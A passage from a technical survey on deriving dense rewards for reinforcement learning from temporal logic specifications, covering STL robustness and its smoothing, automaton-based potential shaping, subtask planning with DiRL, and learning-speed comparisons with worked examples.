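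If the robot in the table had driven on to the centre of the goal, its goal margin would have risen from 0.4 to 1, but its robustness would have stayed at 0.3. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. It is worst when clauses tie. If a robot has to visit two places and its best margin is −3 for both, a run that improves one of them to −2 still scores −3. The same problem occurs over time, because "always" uses only the worst step and "eventually" only the best, so changing most of the steps in a thousand-step run has no effect on the score.

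Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because the reward focuses learning on whatever currently holds the agent back. When their robot placed toast in a toaster, for example, avoiding the toaster mattered only when the gripper was about to touch it. That argument works when one clause is clearly the worst and the agent can improve it, but not when clauses are tied.

A common remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions to which every term contributes. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use

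min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)),

and the same expression without the minus signs for the maximum. The error of each is at most log(n)/β, so a larger β is more accurate but less smooth. For the margins 0.4 and 0.3, β = 10 gives 0.27. With β = 1 the result is −0.34, which marks a successful run as a violation.

The smoothed maximum errs in the other direction, and the error grows with the length of the run. If the task is to get within 1 metre of the goal, a robot that waits 1.2 metres away has a margin of −0.2 at every step. With β = 10, its smoothed value for "eventually" turns positive after 8 steps and reaches 0.49 after 1,000, although it never completes the task. For a fixed β, smoothing can therefore change the optimum, although the same paper states that it does not. A robot that comes within 0.9 metres once and otherwise stays far away scores only about 0.1, less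 than the waiting robot's 0.49.

Some trouble of this kind is unavoidable, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" operator can be sound (its sign always shows whether the formula is satisfied), idempotent (if all clauses have the same value, it returns that value) and smooth everywhere. Suppose one clause is at 0 and the other is positive. A sound and continuous operator must return 0, because the formula switches between violated and satisfied as the first clause crosses 0. Starting with both clauses at 0, raising either one alone therefore has no effect. If the operator is smooth, its slope must then also be zero when both rise together, but idempotence requires it to rise as fast as they do.

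Varnai and Dimarogonas accepted a measure that is not smooth at some ties between clauses. But it is smooth where all M clauses have the same non-zero value, and at those points a small improvement in one clause raises the result by 1/M of that improvement. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) proposes an "exponential robustness" that is sound and increases when any clause improves.

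*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on STL formulas that a vision-language model writes after watching a video of the task. Its smooth minimum is a weighted average that gives lower values more weight, and if any value is negative, it averages only the negative ones. The score therefore always has the right sign, and the waiting robot, with the matching smooth maximum, scores −0.2 however long it waits. But the score jumps when one clause becomes positive while another is still negative. With β = 1 and clauses at −0.001 and −1, the average is −0.73. When the first clause becomes positive, it drops out of the average and the score falls to −1, so the agent loses reward for satisfying a clause. A large β makes the jump negligible but brings back most of the shadowing.

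### Units act as weights

The minimum compares margins as plain numbers, regardless of their units. If the program measured the obstacle margin in centimetres, its lowest value in the table would be 30 instead of 0.3, and the goal would determine the score. After a collision, the obstacle would determine the score instead, because being 1 centimetre too close to it would lower the score as much as being 1 metre too far from the goal. Each run would still pass or fail as before, but the ranking of runs would change.

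Li and colleagues' toast task used positions in space and a gripper position that ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled the gripper margins by hand. Atasever and colleagues automate this step. They take a typical size s of each formula's robustness ρ from successful runs and use tanh(ρ/s), which lies between −1 and 1. In both cases, the scales have much the same role as the weights in a hand-designed reward, so a formula with margins loses part of the advantage of having no numbers to tune.

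### History and late rewards

Aksaray and colleagues describe two obstacles to maximising robustness with standard Q-learning. One, which also arises with true-or-false formulas, is that the right action can depend on the steps remaining and on what the agent has already done. For a task such as reaching x > 3 and staying there for τ steps, they use the last τ positions as the state, and the number of these states can grow exponentially with τ.

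The other obstacle is that Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the robustness of "eventually" is a maximum that is undefined until the run is long enough. The log-sum-exp formula helps here too, because without its logarithm it is a sum of terms e^(βρ), and an agent can collect one of them at every step. This is an approximation, because with random outcomes the exponential gives extra weight to runs that score very high. Aksaray and colleagues derive bounds on the error this approximation introduces.

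In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh point out that a reward for the whole episode also gives the same credit to every state in it. They instead compute robustness over a sliding window, so each state's reward depends on the next few steps. For a cart balancing a pole, they used a 15-step window.

However, adding up window scores changes what the agent maximises. In the extreme case of one-step windows, with the rule "always stay more than 0.5 metres from the obstacle", the run in the table earns 1.7 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.1 = 4.5. A robot with margins of 2, 2, −0.1, 2 and 2 earns 7.9, even though it broke the rule.

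Gómez Ruiz and colleagues point out that shaping a reward with robustness can make it depend on more than the current state. They therefore prefer formulas with short horizons and suggest adding the robustness values to the agent's observations.

Windows also cannot cover a task that takes most of the episode, so Atasever and colleagues use them only for short formulas. For the longest formula, a separate monitor gives a one-time reward of 1/K for each of the K stages.

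### High average robustness, low satisfaction

Suppose one policy always has a robustness of 0.1, and another has a robustness of 2 or −1 with equal chance, depending on events the agent cannot foresee. The first always satisfies the formula, and the second satisfies it half the time. But the second has the higher average robustness, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected robustness chooses it. Robustness therefore lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that optimal policies stay optimal, because it replaces the true-or-false objective with a different one.

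*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) notes that controllers with similar mean robustness can have very different satisfaction rates. One controller's mean robustness fell only from 0.021 to 0.017 between two test conditions, while its satisfaction rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) proves a bound that links the two objectives. In its simplest form, the satisfaction probability is at least the expected robustness divided by the highest robustness any run can have. If that maximum is 2, the bound guarantees 25 per cent for the gambling policy and 5 per cent for the safe one. The policies actually satisfy the formula 50 and 100 per cent of the time, so the bound is correct but ranks them in the wrong order. The two objectives don't conflict in a deterministic environment,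 because if some run has positive robustness, the agent can choose the most robust run every time, and that run satisfies the formula.

Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) argue in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* that expected robustness is a more useful learning objective than satisfaction probability. They prove that for certain systems and "eventually" formulas, maximising expected robustness also maximises the satisfaction probability. When a formula is impossible to satisfy, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so maximising that probability may return any policy, while maximising expected robustness still returns one that comes as close as possible to satisfying the formula.

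Squashing the scores reduces the conflict. With tanh(ρ), the gambling policy still has the higher average, 0.101 against 0.100 for the safe policy. With tanh(ρ/0.5), the gambling policy averages 0.02 and the safe policy 0.20. As the divisor shrinks further, every run scores close to 1 or −1, and the average approaches 2P − 1, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula. The reward then shows only whether a run satisfied the formula, as it did originally, and no longer ranks failures.

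### Monitors with a reward at every step

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (AAAI 2026), Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) argue that a reward computed only from the whole run helps little on long tasks. They build a monitor that gives a reward at every step. Its formulas have the syntax of LTLf, but the labelling function gives each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Negating a formula with value v gives 1 − v, and the other operators use minima and maxima as before.

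Like SPECTRL's task monitor, this monitor keeps numbers in registers, one for each part of the formula. The register for F φ holds the highest value of φ so far, and the register for G φ holds the lowest. After each action, the monitor reads the new labels and updates the registers from the innermost part of the formula outwards. It then gives a reward equal to the value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

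In the robot example, let "near" be 1 − d_goal/4 and let "clear" be the obstacle margin, capped at 1. The run then gives:

| Step | Near | F near | Clear | G clear | F near ∧ G clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reward stops rising at step 2 because of the shadowing problem. A designer can avoid this by writing the two clauses as separate formulas, and the monitor then adds their rewards. With weights of 1, the robot earns 1, 1.05, 0.8, 1 and 1.15, for a total of 5. A robot that never moves also earns 5, because it stays clear of the obstacle at every step, so the choice of weights again matters. If a safety formula's value falls to 0, the monitor replaces all rewards for the rest of the run with a fixed value of zero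 or less.

Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the reward register always holds the formula's value on the run so far. They also prove that the monitor's size grows only linearly with the formula's, while an ordinary deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in it. The monitor is smaller because it keeps history in real-valued registers instead of separate states. They argue that a policy needs to see only the environment's state and the monitor's state, but their definition of these states leaves out the registers. A robot that has been close to the goal earns more than one in the same position that has not, so the agent must also observe the registers for the reward to depend only on the current state.

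### Temporal behaviour trees

Roboticists often describe a task as a behaviour tree, whose inner nodes arrange smaller behaviours in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. A temporal behaviour tree has temporal logic formulas as its leaves. In the version of Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, the leaves are STL formulas and every node has a robustness:

- a sequence node tries every point at which to cut the run in two, takes the smaller of the first child's value before the cut and the second child's value after it, and keeps the best result;
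- a parallel node that requires M of its children takes the M-th largest of their values;
- a fallback node takes the best value that any child reaches on any final part of the run;
- a repetition node divides the run into the required number of parts and takes the worst part under the best division.

The robot's task is a parallel node that requires both of its children, "eventually near the goal" and "always clear of the obstacle". Its score is the second largest of the children's scores, 0.4 and 0.3, which is 0.3, as before. Trees are shorter than formulas for tasks such as "reach S, then at least three of five targets", where an LTL formula has to list the combinations. Searching for the best cut or division can be slow on long runs.

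To reward every step, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use the robustness of the run so far as a potential. In the example, robustness goes from −3 to −2, −1, −0.2 and 0.3, so without discounting the robot earns 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5. These rewards add up to 3.3, the final robustness minus the initial one. In ordinary potential-based shaping, the potential must be zero at the end so that it doesn't change which policy is best. But Krsmanović and Finkbeiner keep the final potential in the sum because it is the objective.

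Two further terms cover cases in which this reward gives no signal. If the robot comes within 0.1 metres of the obstacle, its obstacle margin is −0.4, and nothing it does later can raise the robustness above that. The first term therefore subtracts a penalty at every step that breaks a safety rule, in proportion to the size of the violation. The second uses the summed values of all of a parallel node's children as another potential, so that progress on any child earns some reward. This potential is zero at the end of the episode, so it does not change the objective. In the experiments, the researchers switched it off for parallel nodes that contained a safety rule.

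The sum of the rewards equals the agent's own return only if the potential uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner nevertheless used 1 for the potential and 0.995 for the algorithm, because matching the two cut satisfaction on one task from 64 per cent to zero. They don't explain the drop, but one possibility is that a negative potential with a discount factor below 1 rewards the agent for standing still.

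*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) derives rewards from such trees without using robustness. Each leaf is an LTL formula, and a program translates the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as the agent completes parts of the task. The designer decides how much reward each part earns, for instance 0.75 for reaching a location and 0.25 for staying there. If the agent irreversibly violates a leaf's formula, the net deducts reward and resets the leaf so the agent can try again. An agent that breaks an "always" rule once can therefore still complete the net, and Schmeil and colleagues prove that completion guarantees satisfaction only when no leaf has failed this way.

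## Dense rewards from progress through the automaton

A designer can also derive a potential function from an automaton's record of which subgoals the agent has reached, and so shape the reward without choosing any bonuses.

Camacho and colleagues proposed rewarding progress through the automaton in 2018, in the paper that uses the example of a robot whose patient must take a medicine after lunch. An automaton state has a higher potential when fewer transitions remain to an accepting state. If the whole task is worth a reward of 100, they suggest potentials of 0 before lunch, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medicine. A state from which the automaton can no longer accept has potential 0, so an agent that breaks a rule loses all the potential it has built up. When the episode ends, the program subtracts the final potential from the reward, which keeps the best policy unchanged. They also suggest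 shrinking the potentials as time runs out, so that early progress earns more reward.

### Value iteration on the automaton

A year later, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, replaced the counting of transitions with value iteration, a standard method for computing how much reward an agent can still collect from each state. They treat the reward machine as a tiny environment of its own, in which the agent simply picks the next label and the machine moves accordingly. Every value v(q) starts at 0, and the program repeats

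v(q) ← max over labels [reward + γv(q′)]

until nothing changes. This needs no interaction with the real environment.

The method fails when applied directly to the automaton for the key, the door and the goal, because the label {key, door, goal} takes the automaton from q₀ to acceptance in one move. As a result, q₀, q₁ and q₂ all get the value 1, and the potential contains no information about progress. Letting each proposition mark an event, such as "took the key on this step", and dropping labels in which two events happen on the same step fixes this. Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, prune their automata in a similar way, by removing transitions that would require a robot to be in two places at once.

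After pruning, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the goal, v(q₂) = 1, v(q₁) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and v(q₀) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The episode ends at the goal and on lava, so q₃ and q₄ have the value 0. Camacho and colleagues use the negative of these values as the potential, Φ(s, q) = −v(q). *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same method with Φ = v. The two signs give these shaping rewards:

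| Move | Task reward | Shaping if Φ = −v | Shaping if Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in q₀ | 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 |
| Take the key, q₀ to q₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in q₁ | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Open the door, q₁ to q₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in q₂ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reach the goal, q₂ to q₃ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Lava from q₀ | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Lava from q₁ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Lava from q₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

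With the negative sign, the agent receives no immediate reward for taking the key, but it receives 0.081 per step for turning on the spot. Turning on the spot gives slightly more, 0.09 per step, once the agent has the key, which is the incentive to take it. Stepping on lava gives about 0.9 at once. Camacho and colleagues argue that the agent then receives nothing more, whereas an agent that avoids the hazard keeps accumulating reward. But the two totals are equal, because waiting in q₁ forever earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Only the task reward of 1 makes reaching the goal better than either.

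Toro Icarte and colleagues write that negating v encourages the agent to move towards completion. Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values suggests that this depends on the starting Q-values. Shaping with −v has the same effect as lowering them by 0.81 in q₀, 0.9 in q₁ and 1 in q₂, so an agent whose table starts at zero initially expects less after making progress. But Toro Icarte and colleagues started their tables at 2, far above the highest possible return in this task. The subtraction leaves 1.19, 1.1 and 1, which are still optimistic enough to drive exploration but need less correction. That may be why the negative sign worked in their grid worlds, in which case their results don't justify using it with different starting values.

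Neither sign makes the reward usefully dense. The agent receives a non-zero reward at almost every step, but that reward is the same everywhere in the room, so the agent learns something new only when the automaton changes state.

### What the guarantee covers

The product of the environment and the automaton is an ordinary MDP, and Φ(s, q) is a function of its states, so the potential-shaping theorem applies. Any policy that was optimal for the derived reward remains optimal, as long as shaping uses the same discount factor as training and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

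Because of the requirement at the end of the episode, the lava cannot have a worse potential than the goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues regret this, and Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise automaton potentials for not distinguishing good final states from bad ones. In the table, the goal and the lava give total rewards from q₂ of 2 and 1 with one sign, and 0 and −1 with the other. The difference is 1 in both cases, as it was without shaping.

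The guarantee also assumes that the program has access to the automaton state. If labels are noisy, the agent may have only a probability for each state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines the potential over these probabilities, called a belief, and computes the shaping reward as the discounted difference between the potentials of successive beliefs.

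### The automaton has no map

Value iteration on the automaton assumes that each subgoal takes one step. In the successful episode described earlier, the agent took the key at step 6, opened the door at step 14 and reached the goal at step 25. If no faster route exists, the true values at γ = 0.9 are 0.9²⁴ = 0.08 at the start, 0.15 with the key and 0.35 with the door open, compared with 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on the automaton. The automaton's values are in the right order but the wrong proportions, and they would stay the same if the door were 200 steps further away. They also do not change as the agent approaches the door, so the agent gets no signal that it is getting closer.

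*Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) adds numeric features, such as the distance to the next subgoal, so that the machine can reward the agent for approaching a subgoal as well as for reaching it. Someone has to supply these distances, and a straight-line distance can mislead the agent when a wall blocks the direct path.

Kantaros and Wang leave the reward unchanged and use the automaton to guide exploration. Their agent usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best. When it explores, it either acts at random or takes an action chosen to bring it closer to a label that would advance the automaton. It chooses that action using a model of the environment learned from its own experience, so the method accounts for the environment's layout, unlike the automaton potential. An inaccurate model wastes some exploration but doesn't change the objective.

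### A dropped key still counts

The automaton's state can also stop matching the environment. Once the agent has taken the key, the automaton stays in q₁ even if the agent drops the key. The agent's potential is then the same as if it still held the key, although it has to go back for it. Picking the key up again earns nothing, so shaping doesn't help the agent recover from the mistake. Robot arms have the same problem. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) includes a pick-and-place task in which an arm must get near a block, hold it, lift it and bring it to a target. An arm that drops the block after lifting it has still completed three of the four subgoals.

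A designer can repair this in the formula. If "key" means "is holding the key", the task can be written as

F(key ∧ (key U (door ∧ F goal))) ∧ G ¬lava,

which requires the agent to hold the key until the door opens. Where the door opens only for an agent holding the key, the same runs satisfy both formulas, but the new automaton returns to its first state when the agent drops the key too early. With a potential, repeated pickups still bring no profit. The repair depends on someone foreseeing which kinds of progress the environment can undo.

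### Raising the reward where the agent is stuck

Potential-based shaping gives an agent no lasting reason to complete the feasible part of an impossible task. If a blocked door makes the goal unreachable, every policy is equally good under the derived reward, and shaping keeps them equal. Kwon and colleagues want an agent that completes as much of the task as possible, so they use shaping that is not potential-based.

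Their method first defines the distance from each automaton state to acceptance as the smallest sum of transition difficulties along any path. The difficulty of a transition is log₂(number of all labels / number of labels that trigger it). Their progression reward equals the amount by which a transition reduces this distance, and it never penalizes the agent for moving away. To prevent the agent from accumulating reward by looping, the reward is zero for any transition that the automaton can later undo. Under the repaired key formula, the agent would therefore get no reward for taking the key, because it can lose the key again.

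In their example, the agent must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order and avoid a yellow one. The three propositions give eight labels. Once the agent has one flag, four of the eight labels contain the other, so the distance is log₂(8/4) = 1. The distance from the start is 2, but only because two of the labels contain both flags, which cannot happen when the flags are on different squares. Without that shortcut, the distance would be 4.

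With the published distances, each flag gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, a policy that fetches the blue flag in 10 steps and then runs out of time has a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.39. Another policy completes the task by fetching the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, but its return is 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ = 0.34. The policy that fails therefore has the higher return. A second version, the hybrid reward, adds a penalty for every step without progress. Of the three policies that Kwon and colleagues compare, the one that walks straight to the forbidden yellow flag then has the highest return, because reaching that flag ends the episode and stops the penalties.

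The adaptive part corrects this during training. After every N episodes, the program checks how often the agent has completed the task. If the success rate is below a threshold, it finds the automaton state closest to acceptance that the current policy reaches, and adds a constant θ to the distance of that state and of all states at least as far away. The differences among those states stay the same, but the reward for moving from them to a state closer to acceptance increases. With θ = 100, the reward for reaching the second flag is 101 instead of 1. The return of the successful policy rises to 13.85, while the policy that stops after the blue flag still gets 0.39. The hybrid version also divides its penalty weight by θ at each update, which removes the incentive to run to the yellow flag.

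Kwon and colleagues prove that after some number of updates, an optimal policy for the adapted reward also achieves the best possible progress. They define progress by the furthest automaton state that a policy can reach, so a policy that completes the task once in a hundred episodes has the same progress as one that always completes it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the highest probability of satisfying the specification. In a version of the office task with noisy movements, the method seems to have settled on fetching coffee from the nearer machine, which made the rest of the route longer.

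### Ranked requirements

Many robotics tasks involve little sequencing but several competing requirements. HPRS (hierarchical potential-based reward shaping), which Berducci and colleagues presented in a 2024 paper, sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort, in that order of priority. It scores each requirement between 0 and 1 in the current state, multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranking requirements, and adds the results to get the potential.

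Suppose a robot scores 1 for safety (distance from obstacles), 0.6 for closeness to its target and 0.5 for comfort (smoothness of motion). Its potential is 1 + 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If it comes too close to an obstacle, the safety score drops to 0 and so does the whole potential, however smoothly the robot is moving. The designer supplies a ranking instead of weights, although the scaling of each score still matters. If comfort appears only in the potential, the theorem implies that it may lead the agent to smooth policies sooner but cannot make a smooth policy better than a jerky one that completes the task equally well.

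### Shaping without a discount

Robots that clean or patrol indefinitely have no final state, so the natural objective is the average reward per step. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) adapt shaping to this setting in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*. They use the formula differently, as advice on how to do a task that has its own reward. Their cleaning robot earns reward for finding trash, which tends to appear near people, so the advice is G human_visible (always keep a human in view). If the robot followed this advice strictly, trash would pile up in the empty rooms.

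To build the potential, a program computes all pairs of state and action from which the robot can be certain never to violate the formula. The computation must account for future steps, because a robot that can see a person now may lose sight of them if they step into a side room. The safe pairs get a constant potential, such as 1, and all others get a lower one, such as minus the distance to the nearest safe state. The computation requires knowing which transitions are possible, and the automaton alone does not show this.

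This potential depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best. Jiang and colleagues let that happen and correct it afterwards. Their shaping reward is

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a∗) − Φ(s, a),

where a∗ is the action in s′ that is best for the original task. The agent's current estimate stands in for a∗, since the agent does not know the true one. They prove that the values Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a) solve the corresponding Bellman equation, so adding Φ back recovers the original values. Suppose that leaving the person is really worth 5 and staying is worth 4, while the advice gives them potentials of −2 and 1. The agent learns 7 and 3, adds the potentials, and gets 5 and 4 again. Before it has learned anything, its estimates are zero and the sum is just the potential, so it begins by following the advice and departs from it as evidence accumulates. A method that blocked every action against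 the advice could never make that correction.

### When the easier subgoal is a dead end

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues describe a task on which rewards for progress mislead an agent. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a nine-room building. It must reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right room, without touching an obstacle on the left side of the building. No path leads directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right one.

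The automaton moves to the same state whichever room the agent reaches first, so any reward computed from the automaton alone is the same for both rooms. If the bottom-right room is easier to reach, the agent will probably find it first and learn to go there. Shaping with a potential keeps the route through the top-left room optimal, but the agent has no evidence of this until it has reached the final room, and it visits the top-left room less often as it gets better at reaching the bottom-right one. Jothimurugan and colleagues call this myopic learning in their tutorial.

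With a plain bonus for each subgoal, the agent may prefer a dead end even after unlimited training. Suppose the bottom-right room is 10 steps away and a true dead end, while the top-left room is 40 steps away and the final room is another 40 steps beyond it. If each subgoal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.97, the discounted return is 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.76 for the dead end and 0.97³⁹ + 0.97⁷⁹ ≈ 0.40 for the complete route.

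### Planning over subtasks

The 2021 paper's algorithm, DiRL, translates a SPECTRL specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, such as "in the top-left room", and each edge is a subtask of the form "get from this region to that one while avoiding the obstacle". "Achieve b" becomes one edge, a semicolon connects the end of one graph to the beginning of the next, "or" gives two graphs a common starting point, and "ensuring b" adds a safety condition to every edge. The number of vertices grows only in proportion to the length of the specification. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and rewards it for reaching the next region safely, rather than using a single reward for the whole task. Designers can shape each edge's reward further.

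DiRL gives each edge a length of −log P, where P is the probability that the edge's policy succeeds. Adding lengths along a route is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL searches for this route with Dijkstra's algorithm, which always continues from the unprocessed vertex nearest to the start. It trains a policy for an edge only when the search needs that edge's length.

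Some invented numbers show how this deals with the nine rooms:

1. DiRL trains policies from the start to both possible first rooms. The one for the bottom-right room succeeds 95 per cent of the time (cost 0.05) and the one for the top-left room 80 per cent (cost 0.22).
2. The bottom-right room is nearer, so DiRL continues from there. The best policy it can train for the last leg succeeds 5 per cent of the time, which brings the total cost of that route to 3.05.
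3. The nearest unprocessed vertex is now the top-left room. From there the last leg succeeds 90 per cent of the time, for a total of 0.33.
4. The final room is next, at a cost of 0.33, and DiRL returns the route through the top-left room.

The agent initially favored the easy room just as much, but the search continued to consider the alternative and compared complete routes. The method also guarantees that the combined policy satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−cost), which here is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

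The grid with the key has only one route, so planning cannot find a better one. Splitting the task still helps, because each policy needs to find only its own subgoal by chance.

The order of training also matters because each policy should practise from the states where the agent will begin using it. If the policy for the last leg practises from random points in the top-left room, it may fail from the doorway where the agent arrives. DiRL therefore starts each policy from the states in which the preceding policies end, assuming that it can restart the simulator from any state it has seen. On a physical robot, the agent would have to run the earlier policies each time to reach those states.

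This dependence also weakens the planning. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, but here an edge's weight depends on how the agent reached it. The DiRL paper therefore calls its search order a heuristic, and according to the tutorial, the approach no longer guarantees optimality. DiRL also commits to one path, even if the best way to continue differs between two corners of the same room.

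Like the coffee robot's separate policies, the policy for one edge does not account for what comes next. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw another effect of this in a simulated robot that ran back and forth between two points. Under each policy, the robot ran at full speed until it reached the policy's point, so it overshot before it could turn. A single policy trained on the whole task learned to brake early.

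## Learning speed: what the comparisons measured

Rewarding every subgoal cut the average wait for a first success from 8,000 episodes to about 60 under the simple odds assumed for the grid. Real agents don't follow such simple odds. A few researchers have proved how much exploration a good shaping reward can save. Many more have trained agents on different rewards and compared the results, though the training runs they compare often differ in more than the reward.

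### How much exploration a good guess saves

In 2003, Laud and DeJong proposed judging a reward by its reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead before the rewards separate good actions from bad ones. When the potential is V∗, the horizon is one step. When the only reward comes at the end, the horizon is the whole task. Adding a bonus for each subgoal shortens it to about the distance between subgoals.

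*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proved a bound on the regret of one algorithm. Regret after T episodes is the sum, over those episodes, of the gap between the best possible expected return and the expected return of the policy the agent used. The algorithm builds on UCBVI, a standard method that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and plans with them. To make the agent explore, UCBVI adds a bonus of roughly H/√N to the reward of each action in each state, where H is the horizon and N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

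The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value of each state and a factor β, at least 1, such that

V∗(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state.

The modified algorithm scales its exploration bonus by the guess Ṽ instead of the horizon H, so the bonus shrinks sooner, and it caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

This cap lets the agent give up on whole regions. An action cannot be worth more than its immediate reward plus the average of βṼ(s′) over the next states. If that ceiling is below V∗(s) by at least Δ, the agent abandons the action after a number of tries that grows like (βṼmax/Δ)², where Ṽmax is the largest guess. For example, if V∗(s) and Ṽmax are both 1 and a wrong turn gives no immediate reward and leads to a room with a guess of 0.3, then β = 1.5 gives a ceiling of 0.45 and a gap of 0.55. The agent abandons the wrong turn after about 7 tries, ignoring constants and a logarithmic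 factor. With β = 4, the ceiling is 1.2, which is above V∗(s), so the agent cannot use the guess to rule out the wrong turn.

States that the agent can reach only through abandoned actions drop out of the search. If S′ is the set of states that remain and A is the set of actions, the main term of the regret bound is, up to logarithms,

HβṼmax √(|S′| |A| T),

whereas plain UCBVI has H² in place of HβṼmax and all the states in place of S′. The average regret per episode is this term divided by T, so ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes that the bound requires for a given average regret. Replacing H with βṼmax can matter far more. With H = 100 and βṼmax = 1.5, it lowers the required number of episodes by a factor of over 4,000. Much of that saving needs no shaping, however, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. No return can then exceed 1, and an algorithm that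 knew this could use 1 in place of H.

The proof covers only finite environments with a known reward function, and it requires that the guess multiplied by β not be too low anywhere. A low guess on the best route can keep the agent from finding that route, whereas a bad potential in ordinary shaping doesn't change which policy is best. The algorithm also never adds a shaping reward to the task reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover what most designers do.

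Even so, the theorem helps explain why potentials computed from an automaton alone give limited guidance. The automaton's values are never too low, but they are the same in every square of a room. Used as Ṽ, they could rule out a step onto lava but not a walk in the wrong direction.

In simulations on small mazes, Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by multiplying V∗ by a random factor in each state. A designer doesn't have V∗, so this tests the theory more than its practical use. The full method generally had the lowest regret, followed by a version with only the cap. The gain was large in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the guess ruled out the half without the goal. It was much smaller when the agent started at one end, because there was only one way to go. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, especially in the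 corridors. An algorithm that found β during training did about as well as one that was given it, as long as β was moderate.

### Monitors against the environments' own rewards

Adalat and Belardinelli ran the most direct comparison between hand-written and derived rewards. In twelve small environments, they trained agents on a manual reward, usually the one that comes with the environment, on a true-or-false monitor, and on their own monitor, which gives reward according to how fully a formula holds. In the six grid worlds, agents learned with Q-learning over 500 runs of 2,000 episodes, with at most 100 steps per episode. In the six control tasks, they learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for neural-network policies, over 10 runs of at least 500,000 steps.

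At the end of each episode, a separate function scored how much of the task the agent had completed. The agents never received this score. The table gives the average score over all of training, in per cent, so an agent that learned early scores higher than one that reached the same level late.

| Environment | Manual reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
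| Cart Pole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

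The manual reward came first in nine of the twelve environments, the quantitative monitor in two and the true-or-false monitor in one. Across all twelve, the manual reward averaged 63 per cent, the quantitative monitor 55 and the true-or-false monitor 43. Denser derived rewards therefore helped, but on average they did worse than the manual rewards.

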